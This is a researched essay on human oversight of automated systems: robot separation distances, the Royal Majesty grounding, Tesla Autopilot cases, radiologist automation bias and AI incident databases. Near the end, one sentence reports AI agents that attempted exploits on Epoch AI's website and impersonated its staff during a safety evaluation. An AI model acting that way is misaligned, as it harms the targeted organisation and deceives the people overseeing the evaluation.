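A fence is impractical if a worker has to fit screws into a part while the robot holds it. Some factories instead use laser scanners or cameras that measure how far away people are, and slow or stop the arm when someone comes too close. The distance has to cover everything that moves before the arm is still:

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes a time tᵣ to detect the person and send a stop command, and the robot then takes a time tₛ to stop. The first term is how far the person travels in the total time, tᵣ + tₛ. The second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and B is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a person's hand or arm reaching past the point where the scanner detects the body, and Z allows for errors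 in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. C and Z add up to 0.3 metres. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one condition. All distances are in metres.

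| Invented case | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Robot's travel while braking | Margins | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person, normal load | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| Heavier part, arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| Person runs at 3 metres per second | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Arm slowed to 0.3 metres per second | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

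The person's movement is the largest item in the first three rows, so a faster scanner or better brakes may save more space than a slower arm would. The table also shows how a safe installation can become unsafe without a scanner fault. If engineers set the distance at 1.32 metres and the factory later switches to a heavier part, the arm may still be moving when a walking person reaches it. Someone has to measure the stopping time again after every such change.

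Slowing the arm lets people come closer, but it does not make contact safe. To allow contact, designers limit how hard the robot can press or strike, and make it stop when it detects a collision. How much force is safe depends on the surface that touches the person. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, is mild when spread over a padded surface but can pierce skin when applied through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre.

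*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes how the German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight robot with knives, needles and screwdrivers on lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue. Even a light robot can therefore injure a worker if its tool is sharp.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies the term "collaborative" to a particular use of a robot, not to the robot itself. Whoever installs the robot has to assess the whole application, including the tool, the part it holds and the surrounding space. The revision also adds requirements for separation distance and contact force that were previously in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It sets clearer reliability requirements for safety functions, such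 as stopping the arm when a scanner detects someone.

Robots of this kind already work beside people on car assembly lines. The Spokesman-Review's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future* reports that General Motors has about 50 at its Factory ZERO plant in Detroit, where walls separate workers from most older robots. The company says the robots working beside people improve safety and ergonomics. James Cotton, who leads the local union branch, worries about his members' safety and says one robot recently malfunctioned. The article does not describe the malfunction or mention an injury. The company and Cotton could both be right, because a robot that spares workers from heavy lifting may reduce back injuries while adding a risk of being hit.

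### Robots that move among people

A robot that travels on pavements has no fence to keep people away, and the people it meets have no training. Gazeta.ru (2025), citing the New York Post, reports that Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, sued Starship Technologies, which makes small food delivery robots. She alleges that a robot ahead of her in a car park suddenly turned round, hit her and knocked her down, then started moving towards her again while she was on the ground. A police report noted that she appeared injured and had a cut about 10 centimetres long on her arm. Her representatives later said that her injuries included a fractured spine.

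The police report supports the claim that she was hurt, but not her account of how the robot moved. The robot's camera images and motor commands could show whether it detected her before turning and after she fell. If it did move towards her again, it made an error similar to the Cruise taxi's, and the same rule of staying still after any possible contact would have prevented it.

The separation formula still applies to a mobile robot, but its terms are harder to determine. In a factory, engineers can measure how fast people approach and how long the arm takes to stop on a level floor. Outdoors, a child may run out from behind a parked car, and wet leaves or a slope may lengthen the stopping distance. If the robot first detects the child half a metre away, a setting that requires 1.3 metres of separation cannot help. The robot must already be driving slowly enough to stop within the distance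 it can see.

Cutting the power works well for most fixed arms, whose brakes engage when the power goes off, and wheeled robots can use similar brakes. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall if it loses power while standing. If a robot 1.7 metres tall fell stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. At 70 kilograms, it could badly injure anyone beside it, and an emergency stop meant to protect that person could cause the fall.

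A walking robot therefore needs a way to stop that leaves it stable, such as crouching or sitting down before the motors switch off. But these movements use the same motors, sensors and balance software that may have just failed. Designers can add a second set of controls, or joints that fold slowly without power, but each has to work from any posture, including when the robot is carrying a box on a staircase. The problem is easier to solve for repairs, because technicians can hang the robot from a frame or lay it on the floor, and then lock out its battery as they would any other source of energy.

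Learned controllers are also harder to check for safety. An engineer can list the movements in a conventional robot's program and check which could reach a person. A controller that has learned to turn camera images into movements has no such list, and an unfamiliar image may produce a movement that nobody saw in testing. A separate fixed program can limit the robot's speed and force whatever the learned controller commands. This suits an arm bolted to the floor, which can always slow down. A walking robot that has been bumped may have to swing a leg out quickly to avoid falling, so a strict speed limit could protect a bystander from the leg but cause the robot to fall on them.

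## People who are meant to catch the machine's errors

Fences, interlocks and padlocks protect factory workers even when nobody is paying attention. Many other automated systems depend on a person to notice an error and step in. Uber's test operator had that job in Tempe, and so do detectives who check face matches and drivers who follow a navigation app. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people so often fail at this job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took most of her examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits.

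### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those leftover tasks are mostly rare and difficult, such as noticing that something has gone wrong, working out what it is, and taking over.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level by hand with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and has to take over when it is already behaving abnormally.

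The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time for that.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

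Finally, the operator may be worse at the task than the machine. In the Thai eye-screening trial, the specialists who checked the system's work detected fewer sight-threatening cases than the system did. A specialist who disagrees with such a system cannot easily tell which of them is right.

Improving the machine can make these problems worse. Suppose a control system fails once in 1,000 hours and an operator works 1,600 hours a year. The operator deals with a failure every seven or eight months. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the operator deals with one about every six years, and many operators will change jobs before they see any. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

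Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it does not measure how often operators fail. The results for automation in those studies are mixed. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Whether automation helps therefore depends partly on how busy the person already is.

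### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage.

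The cable connecting the ship's satellite receiver to its antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had come loose enough to interrupt the signal. Investigators could not establish what loosened it. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from compass heading and speed without accounting for wind or current.

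The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. It also marked its position data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably did not hear the chirps.

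The autopilot accepted the estimated positions as if they came from satellites, because two designs that each made some sense on their own combined to hide the fault. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that other equipment would check whether the data were marked invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank or unchanging positions, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check the mark.

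The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning estimate. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, both estimates were wrong but agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound.

The ship drifted about 17 nautical miles over roughly 34 hours, an average of half a nautical mile an hour, or 15 metres a minute. At its average speed of about 19 knots, this was equivalent to steering 1.5 degrees off course, which nobody on the bridge could have felt or seen on the open sea. At that rate, the difference from an accurate independent position would have exceeded the 200-metre limit in about 13 minutes.

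The crew had several ways to check the ship's position, but not all of them were independent of the receiver.

| Check | Independent of the satellite receiver? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting the position on a chart every hour | No | Officers copied the position from the receiver |
| Map on the radar screen | No | It showed the ship on its planned track |
| Position alarm | No, once the receiver used dead reckoning | It stayed silent |
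| Loran-C, which uses radio signals from land | Yes | Officers treated it as a backup |
| Depth alarm | Yes | Someone had left it set to 0 metres, the harbour setting |
| Buoys | Yes | One officer misidentified a buoy, and another reported one he had not seen |
| Lookouts | Yes | The officer on watch acknowledged their reports but did nothing |

More careful plotting would still have copied the same wrong positions. Plotting gave the officers a chance every hour to notice the letters on the receiver, but none of them did until after the grounding. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem with logs.

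The chief officer testified that he compared the receiver with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the positions should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the two systems.

At about 6.45 p.m. he saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He could not see it properly because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. It was bad luck that a buoy appeared where and when he expected one, but he did not look for other evidence.

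The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never found the next buoy. When the captain asked, he said he had seen it. He later explained that the receiver showed the ship on track and that the radar might have missed the buoy. He took no action when lookouts reported high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, or when they later reported blue and white water straight ahead. This is a clear case of automation bias, because he kept trusting the display despite growing evidence against it.

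Some of the remaining checks needed very little effort. If the depth alarm had been set to its usual 3 metres, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the ship hit the shoal. Changing the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles would have brought Nantucket onto the screen.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act, poor training by the cruise line, and faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures. Spreading the blame this way is reasonable. The equipment had been accurate for more than three years, so trusting it had nearly always been right. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, mostly while it was working normally, and probably had little practice with malfunctions. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly.

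The NTSB also recommended alarms that sound until someone silences them, and bridge systems that compare positions from independent receivers. Both would help even when the officer on watch is bored, a problem that telling officers to be more vigilant would not have solved.

### Tesla Autopilot and the driver's attention

The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day to find the error, while a driver may have only seconds. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed to traffic, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary.

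The car therefore has to check whether the driver is paying attention, which it cannot measure directly. Autopilot long relied on the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. This is a weak proxy because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect that the driver is looking at a phone, but not whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else.

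NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. It examined crashes, tested cars and studied how the system kept drivers engaged, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). After discussions with the agency, Tesla announced in December 2023 that it would recall every model with any version of Autopilot and repair the cars with a software update. Tesla wrote in its filing, as quoted by NHTSA, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

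The agency closed its investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part, Teslarati reports. It also began investigating whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued and early tests of updated cars had raised concerns. The Washington Times (2024) adds that drivers could easily opt out of many of the new safeguards.

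By January 2026, Tesla had repaired 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a high rate for a recall, but it only counts cars that received the update, not whether their drivers now watch the road. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long drivers looked away, or how often they crashed per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update.

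Even an attentive driver may rely on the car for a warning, and the car can give one only if it detects that it is having trouble. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes a separate federal investigation of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. The agency is examining nine crashes in which fog or other poor conditions kept the cameras from picking out hazards and the software did not quickly alert drivers to take control. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine.

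The faster a car is travelling, the earlier its driver needs a warning. At 62 mph (28 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 96 metres to stop. At that speed, the car covers 96 metres in 3.5 seconds, so a warning 2 seconds before it reaches a stationary obstacle comes too late for the driver to avoid a collision by braking alone. A driver who has been looking down may need longer than 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening.

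### The Miami verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists what the company was ordered to pay. The full compensatory amounts in the table are Tesla's share divided by 0.33.

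| Damages | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The jury assigned Tesla only a third of the responsibility, but the company owes about three-quarters of the total because the punitive damages applied to it alone.

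Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash. On 9 November 2026, it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

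McGee's recklessness does not by itself clear Tesla, because the makers of a system that steers well for hours can expect some drivers to stop watching, and can design for that. But even if the misuse was foreseeable, a particular safeguard might not have stopped this driver. Investigators could test that by working out whether a stricter attention monitor would have sounded an alert or slowed the car soon enough.

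### Doctors who check a computer's reading

Hospitals face a similar problem when a doctor reviews a computer's reading of a scan. In an invented example, software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist working alone misses 200 of them. The hospital recalls a patient if either of them suspects cancer. In the table, their errors are assumed to be independent, meaning that the radiologist is equally likely to miss a cancer whether or not the software misses it.

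| Way of working | Cancers missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 |
| Radiologist alone | 200 |
| Radiologist decides before seeing the software's result | 20 |
| Radiologist sees the result first and accepts 80 per cent of its wrong "clear" results without a proper look | 84 |

In the last row, the radiologist accepts 80 of the software's 100 misses. The radiologist reads the other 20 properly but still misses four, so the hospital pays for a second reader who catches only 16 extra cancers instead of 80. Real errors would overlap more than the third row assumes, because a faint tumour is hard for both readers to detect. Recalling patients whenever either reader is suspicious also increases false alarms.

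Researchers can measure automation bias by showing doctors old images with known diagnoses and giving deliberately wrong advice on some of them. The researchers then compare these doctors' readings with those of similar doctors who saw the same images without advice. This test can isolate the effect of the advice, but the doctors know that no patient is at risk. They may also become suspicious if the software is wrong more often than it would be in daily work.

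To check whether a detection tool weakens doctors' skills, a hospital could measure how often its doctors find growths in the bowel without computer help, both before they start using the tool and after several months of using it. A fall in the rate would be a warning sign, but the later patients might have had fewer growths, or the doctors might have been busier. Randomly choosing which doctors use the tool, then testing all of them without it, would give much stronger evidence.

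The division of work between people and software also matters. Suppose a screening programme has two radiologists read each of 10,000 scans, for a total of 20,000 readings. It could instead use software to pick out the 1,000 most suspicious scans for two readers and give the other 9,000 to one reader each. That takes 11,000 readings, or 45 per cent fewer. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the radiologists keep practising and do more than approve the software's results.

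If the software gives a low score to a scan with cancer, this arrangement leaves only one radiologist to find it, and that radiologist may look less carefully after learning that the score is low. Hiding the score until the radiologist has recorded a decision would reduce that effect. A programme would still have to count the cancers that appear between screenings to find out whether it was missing more than before.

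### What a workable check requires

A human check can work only if the person has enough time. Bainbridge argues that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, its designers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build it. When stopping is safe and causes little disruption, the machine can stop and wait. This suits a factory arm, but not an aircraft in flight or a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

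The person also needs information that does not come from the system under review. On the Royal Majesty, that information came from Loran-C, the water depth and the view from the bridge. A radiologist has the scan itself, if there is time to read it properly. Someone who sees only a machine's conclusion and its confidence score can check whether the two look plausible together, but cannot discover that both are wrong.

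People who catch a machine's errors need the authority to make others act on their judgement. The reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the Kenwood gun alert within two minutes, but police still went to the school. An operator who has this authority may still be reluctant to use it. If stopping a production line costs thousands of pounds and managers question every false stop, the operator will tend to wait for more evidence. Managers can counter this by accepting some needless stops, as hospitals accept some false alarms.

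Bainbridge suggests that operators stay in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator where that is impossible. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast and precise reactions requires a realistic one. Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should also cover general ways to diagnose unfamiliar problems. Teaching them only to follow written procedures will not prepare them for situations the procedures leave out.

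Organisations rarely know how good their human checks are unless they test them. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 results in a row, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped looking. Adding a few known errors to the work can show which is true. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true detection rate is probably between about 39 and 78 per cent. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the check misses a substantial share of errors. The test errors have to be few, and the reviewer should know that some errors are tests, because Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it. The organisation also has to remove the test errors before they can affect anyone.

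## What studies of many failures find in common

Researchers looking for patterns across many failures rely mostly on collections of public reports, because nobody can test every automated system in use by planting known errors, as a hospital can with its own reviewers. Several studies have drawn their cases from two of these collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository.

### How the collections work

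*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database. McGregor argued that companies repeat the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. Anyone can submit an article or other document as a report, and the editors group all reports about one event under a single incident number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports in 2020.

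*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the current rules for what counts as an incident. A specific event must have caused harm or nearly done so, and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power counts as near harm, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

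Incidents in the database can involve very different amounts of harm. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, which the database lists as one incident. Two companies' delivery robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, which it lists as two. Both listings follow the rules, but the number of incidents doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

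AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Its editors select cases by hand and include a wider range of them, such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. The collection held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The two collections are difficult to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found only six compatible data fields, and neither collection had enough detail to analyse causes thoroughly.

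*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used a copy of the AI Incident Database downloaded on 13 January 2025, when the database held 874 incidents. The table shows its later growth, based on numbers from three of Daniel Atherton's quarterly roundups. The figure for February to April 2026 comes from the gap between the numbers in two of those roundups.

| Period | Incident numbers added | Total |
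|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

By 16 November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828. This only approximates the number of incidents, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. The collection has roughly doubled in under two years.

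### Why a rising count is not a failure rate

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, Booth (2026) writes in TIME, citing the database. This could mean that AI is failing more often, but there are other explanations. The number of recorded incidents is

N = U × r × q

where U is how many times people use the systems, r is the chance of a failure per use, and q is the share of failures that reach the database. In the invented example below, the count doubles from 10 to 20 in four different ways.

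| Invented year | Uses | Failures per 100,000 uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 10% | 20 |
| More failures per use | 10 million | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| Safer systems, much more use | 40 million | 0.5 | 10% | 20 |

The database supplies only the count, N. In the last row, the systems have become twice as safe, but someone who looked only at N would think they had become less safe.

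Editors' choices also affect q. The batch for May to July 2026 had 148 incidents, 39 more than the one before, and at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that he noticed reports of fake election videos there and then deliberately worked backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that counts for past years also keep changing.

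The mix of cases has also changed. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents. Of the 148 incidents in the 2026 batch, Atherton puts 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under synthetic sexual images. Most of those 64 involve people who deliberately used AI to deceive or hurt someone. Only 18 of the 148 concern robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world, so growth in the total is weak evidence that factory robots or automated cars fail more often.

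The OECD's incident monitor, which groups news articles about the same event, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. According to its website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Measuring incidents this way adjusts for growing coverage of AI, but not for how much AI is used. More articles about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share without making any system safer.

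Failure rates are easier to calculate for aviation than for AI because passenger miles measure how much airlines are used. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI systems have no common unit of use, since a sepsis model scores patients, a photo app labels pictures and a robotaxi drives miles, so researchers need a separate failure rate for each.

### Products that do not do their job

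Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many AI products on the market do not work. From more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They divided up the cases, tagged each with a cause, and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. They then chose well-known cases to illustrate the categories. Because AIAAIC collects incidents and controversies, the share of cases they selected, about a third, is not an estimate of how often AI systems fail.

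Their first category is impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict criminality from a person's face. Faces have no plausible connection to criminality, so better engineering could not have helped. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the necessary data do not exist. Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but many victims never report them, and police find more crime where they patrol most.

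Engineering failures include bad design, bad execution and missing safety features. After the BBC uncovered cheating in English tests for foreign students in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. ETS classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the tests classed as invalid, about 340 to 10,200 were classed wrongly. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because the system had too few protections for people who had not cheated.

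Raji and colleagues cite Idaho's formula for limiting disability assistance as an example of bad execution. Its developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of data errors, but built the formula on the rest. The researchers' example of a missing safety feature is a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence with a wave. The company found that other movements could switch it off by accident.

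Some systems fail only after release, when they meet new conditions, an attacker or an unexpected use. Las Vegas police, for example, used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches, which raised the risk of false matches. Communication failures occur when sellers misdescribe what a product can do. Amazon's face recognition product falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots when the American Civil Liberties Union tested it on the default settings. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent, but it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent. At least one police client said it did not know that the default needed changing.

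The categories overlap. Raji and colleagues put Epic's first sepsis model under bad execution because Epic had apparently tested it too little. But Epic had also used billing codes as the training target, and Raji and colleagues count the choice of target as part of design. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist for developers than for counting causes.

### Does debate assume that AI works?

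Raji and colleagues also claim that critics of AI often assume that it works. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups and rarely whether it can identify good workers. A program that picked applicants at random would usually pass such an audit, even though it would be worthless to everyone.

A system can work and still do harm, so asking whether it works is only a first step. The pneumonia model predicted deaths in hospital well, but would have been dangerous for deciding whom to send home. Scammers who clone a daughter's voice to deceive her mother do more damage when the software works better. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature". But the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page in November 2026 concerned AI agents that attempted exploits on the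 website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff during another company's safety evaluation. The danger in such a case comes from what the agents can do.

Raji and colleagues also argue that there is no need to weigh harms against benefits when a product does not work, but few products fail so completely. At Michigan, Epic's first model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so even that model had a benefit to weigh against its false alarms.

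### Other ways to sort failures

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed AI failures by date and saw "an exponential trend". The list has 16 entries from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from 2015 and 2016. It includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and leaves out deliberate attacks. Sixteen hand-picked entries are far too few to establish an exponential trend, especially since recent failures are easier to find online. The selection is also inconsistent. They say that accidents with industrial robots do not result from the machines' intelligence, yet they list a robot that grabbed and killed a man in 2015. They also list a champion-level Go program because it lost a single game.

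Scott and Yampolskiy replaced the timeline with a system that codes failures by who suffered what kind of harm, whether anyone intended or should have foreseen it, how hard it was to prevent, and at what stage of development the fault arose. They admit that the codes for intention and preventability are partly subjective. They also say the Uber car in Tempe dismissed the pedestrian as a false positive, which the car's records contradict.

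Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, deal with missing facts more openly. They label each system's goal, then the methods it probably used, then the technical causes of its failure. Their worked example is a social media service that translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest. The goal, translation, is clear from press reports. Annotators infer the rest from similar past incidents and their own expertise, and mark each label as "known" or "potential".

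In the first 41 incidents, only 49 per cent of the labels were "known". Each incident had an average of 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for methods and 3.8 for causes. Goals are nearly always known, and if all of them were known here, only about 39 per cent of the labels for methods and causes were. Most of the scheme's labels for causes are therefore informed guesses, though they are marked as such.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that technical terms leave out the organisation around a system. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber had a way to supervise its operators but rarely used it, which the AI safety research term "absent supervision" would leave out. Their other cases include IBM's Watson cancer tool, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million. Privacy laws kept the tool's developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines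 and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help.

Raji and Dobbe are right that a purely technical account misses much of what went wrong. But the NTSB listed Uber's weak oversight only as a contributing factor, so they overstate its finding when they write that it declared Uber's safety culture the official cause.

### One collision under six schemes

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) describes a collision in Las Vegas that shows how much the schemes can differ. A driverless shuttle bus stopped for a truck that was reversing across its path, but it left too little room and did not sound its horn. The operator on board could not quickly sound the horn or move the shuttle, because company policy kept the manual controller locked in a storage compartment during rides. The truck driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would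 stop at a reasonable distance, and the truck's wheel clipped the shuttle's fender.

Chanda and Banerjee sort failures into 28 kinds by whether the error was in a system's input, processing or output, and whether someone did the wrong thing or left something out. The table gives their classification of the collision and applies the other schemes' definitions to it.

| Scheme | Likely classification |
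|---|---|
| Chanda and Banerjee | Omission in the input: developers left out a situation that needed a decision |
| Raji and colleagues | Missing safety feature, or an unanticipated interaction |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Financial harm to a company, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, arose in design |
| Pittaras and McGregor | Goal: automated driving (known). Cause: poor handling of an unfamiliar situation (potential) |
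| Raji and Dobbe | Company policy that kept the controls from the operator |
| Yampolskiy and Spellchecker | New entry only if no earlier failure counts as the same kind |

Even Chanda and Banerjee's classification of the shuttle failure is open to dispute. The shuttle detected the truck and stopped but did not sound its horn, so the error was arguably an omission in the output. They classify it differently partly because they consider output errors only after ruling out errors in the input and processing.

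The choice of scheme also affects the remedy. Chanda and Banerjee recommend using AI to search traffic camera footage for unusual situations to train future vehicles on. That could help with many other situations, but it would take years. Someone who starts with the company's policy would put the controller within the operator's reach, which the company could do the same day. The company should have taken both measures.

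### How far coders agree on causes

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement in the news-based study of navigation accidents, comes from this formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 30 per cent by chance, κ is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or 0.71.

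*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* reports the same kappa for two researchers who sorted the 874 incidents by type of failure. The navigation study reached 0.79 for technological causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports 0.89 for 156 breakdowns of a company's AI service, which engineers sorted into four root causes. The causes may have been clearer because the engineers were classifying failures in production systems rather than press stories. But they rechecked only 31 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1. Four broad causes may also be easier to agree on than a long list.

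As in the navigation study, coders can agree and still be wrong if the press reports are wrong. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), several critics have found that media reports usually lack the technical detail needed to explain a failure, and most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no expert report. Broad labels can also group together failures that need different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of two collisions that are both labelled "distribution shift", although one car failed to detect braking and the other failed to interpret a stop sign.

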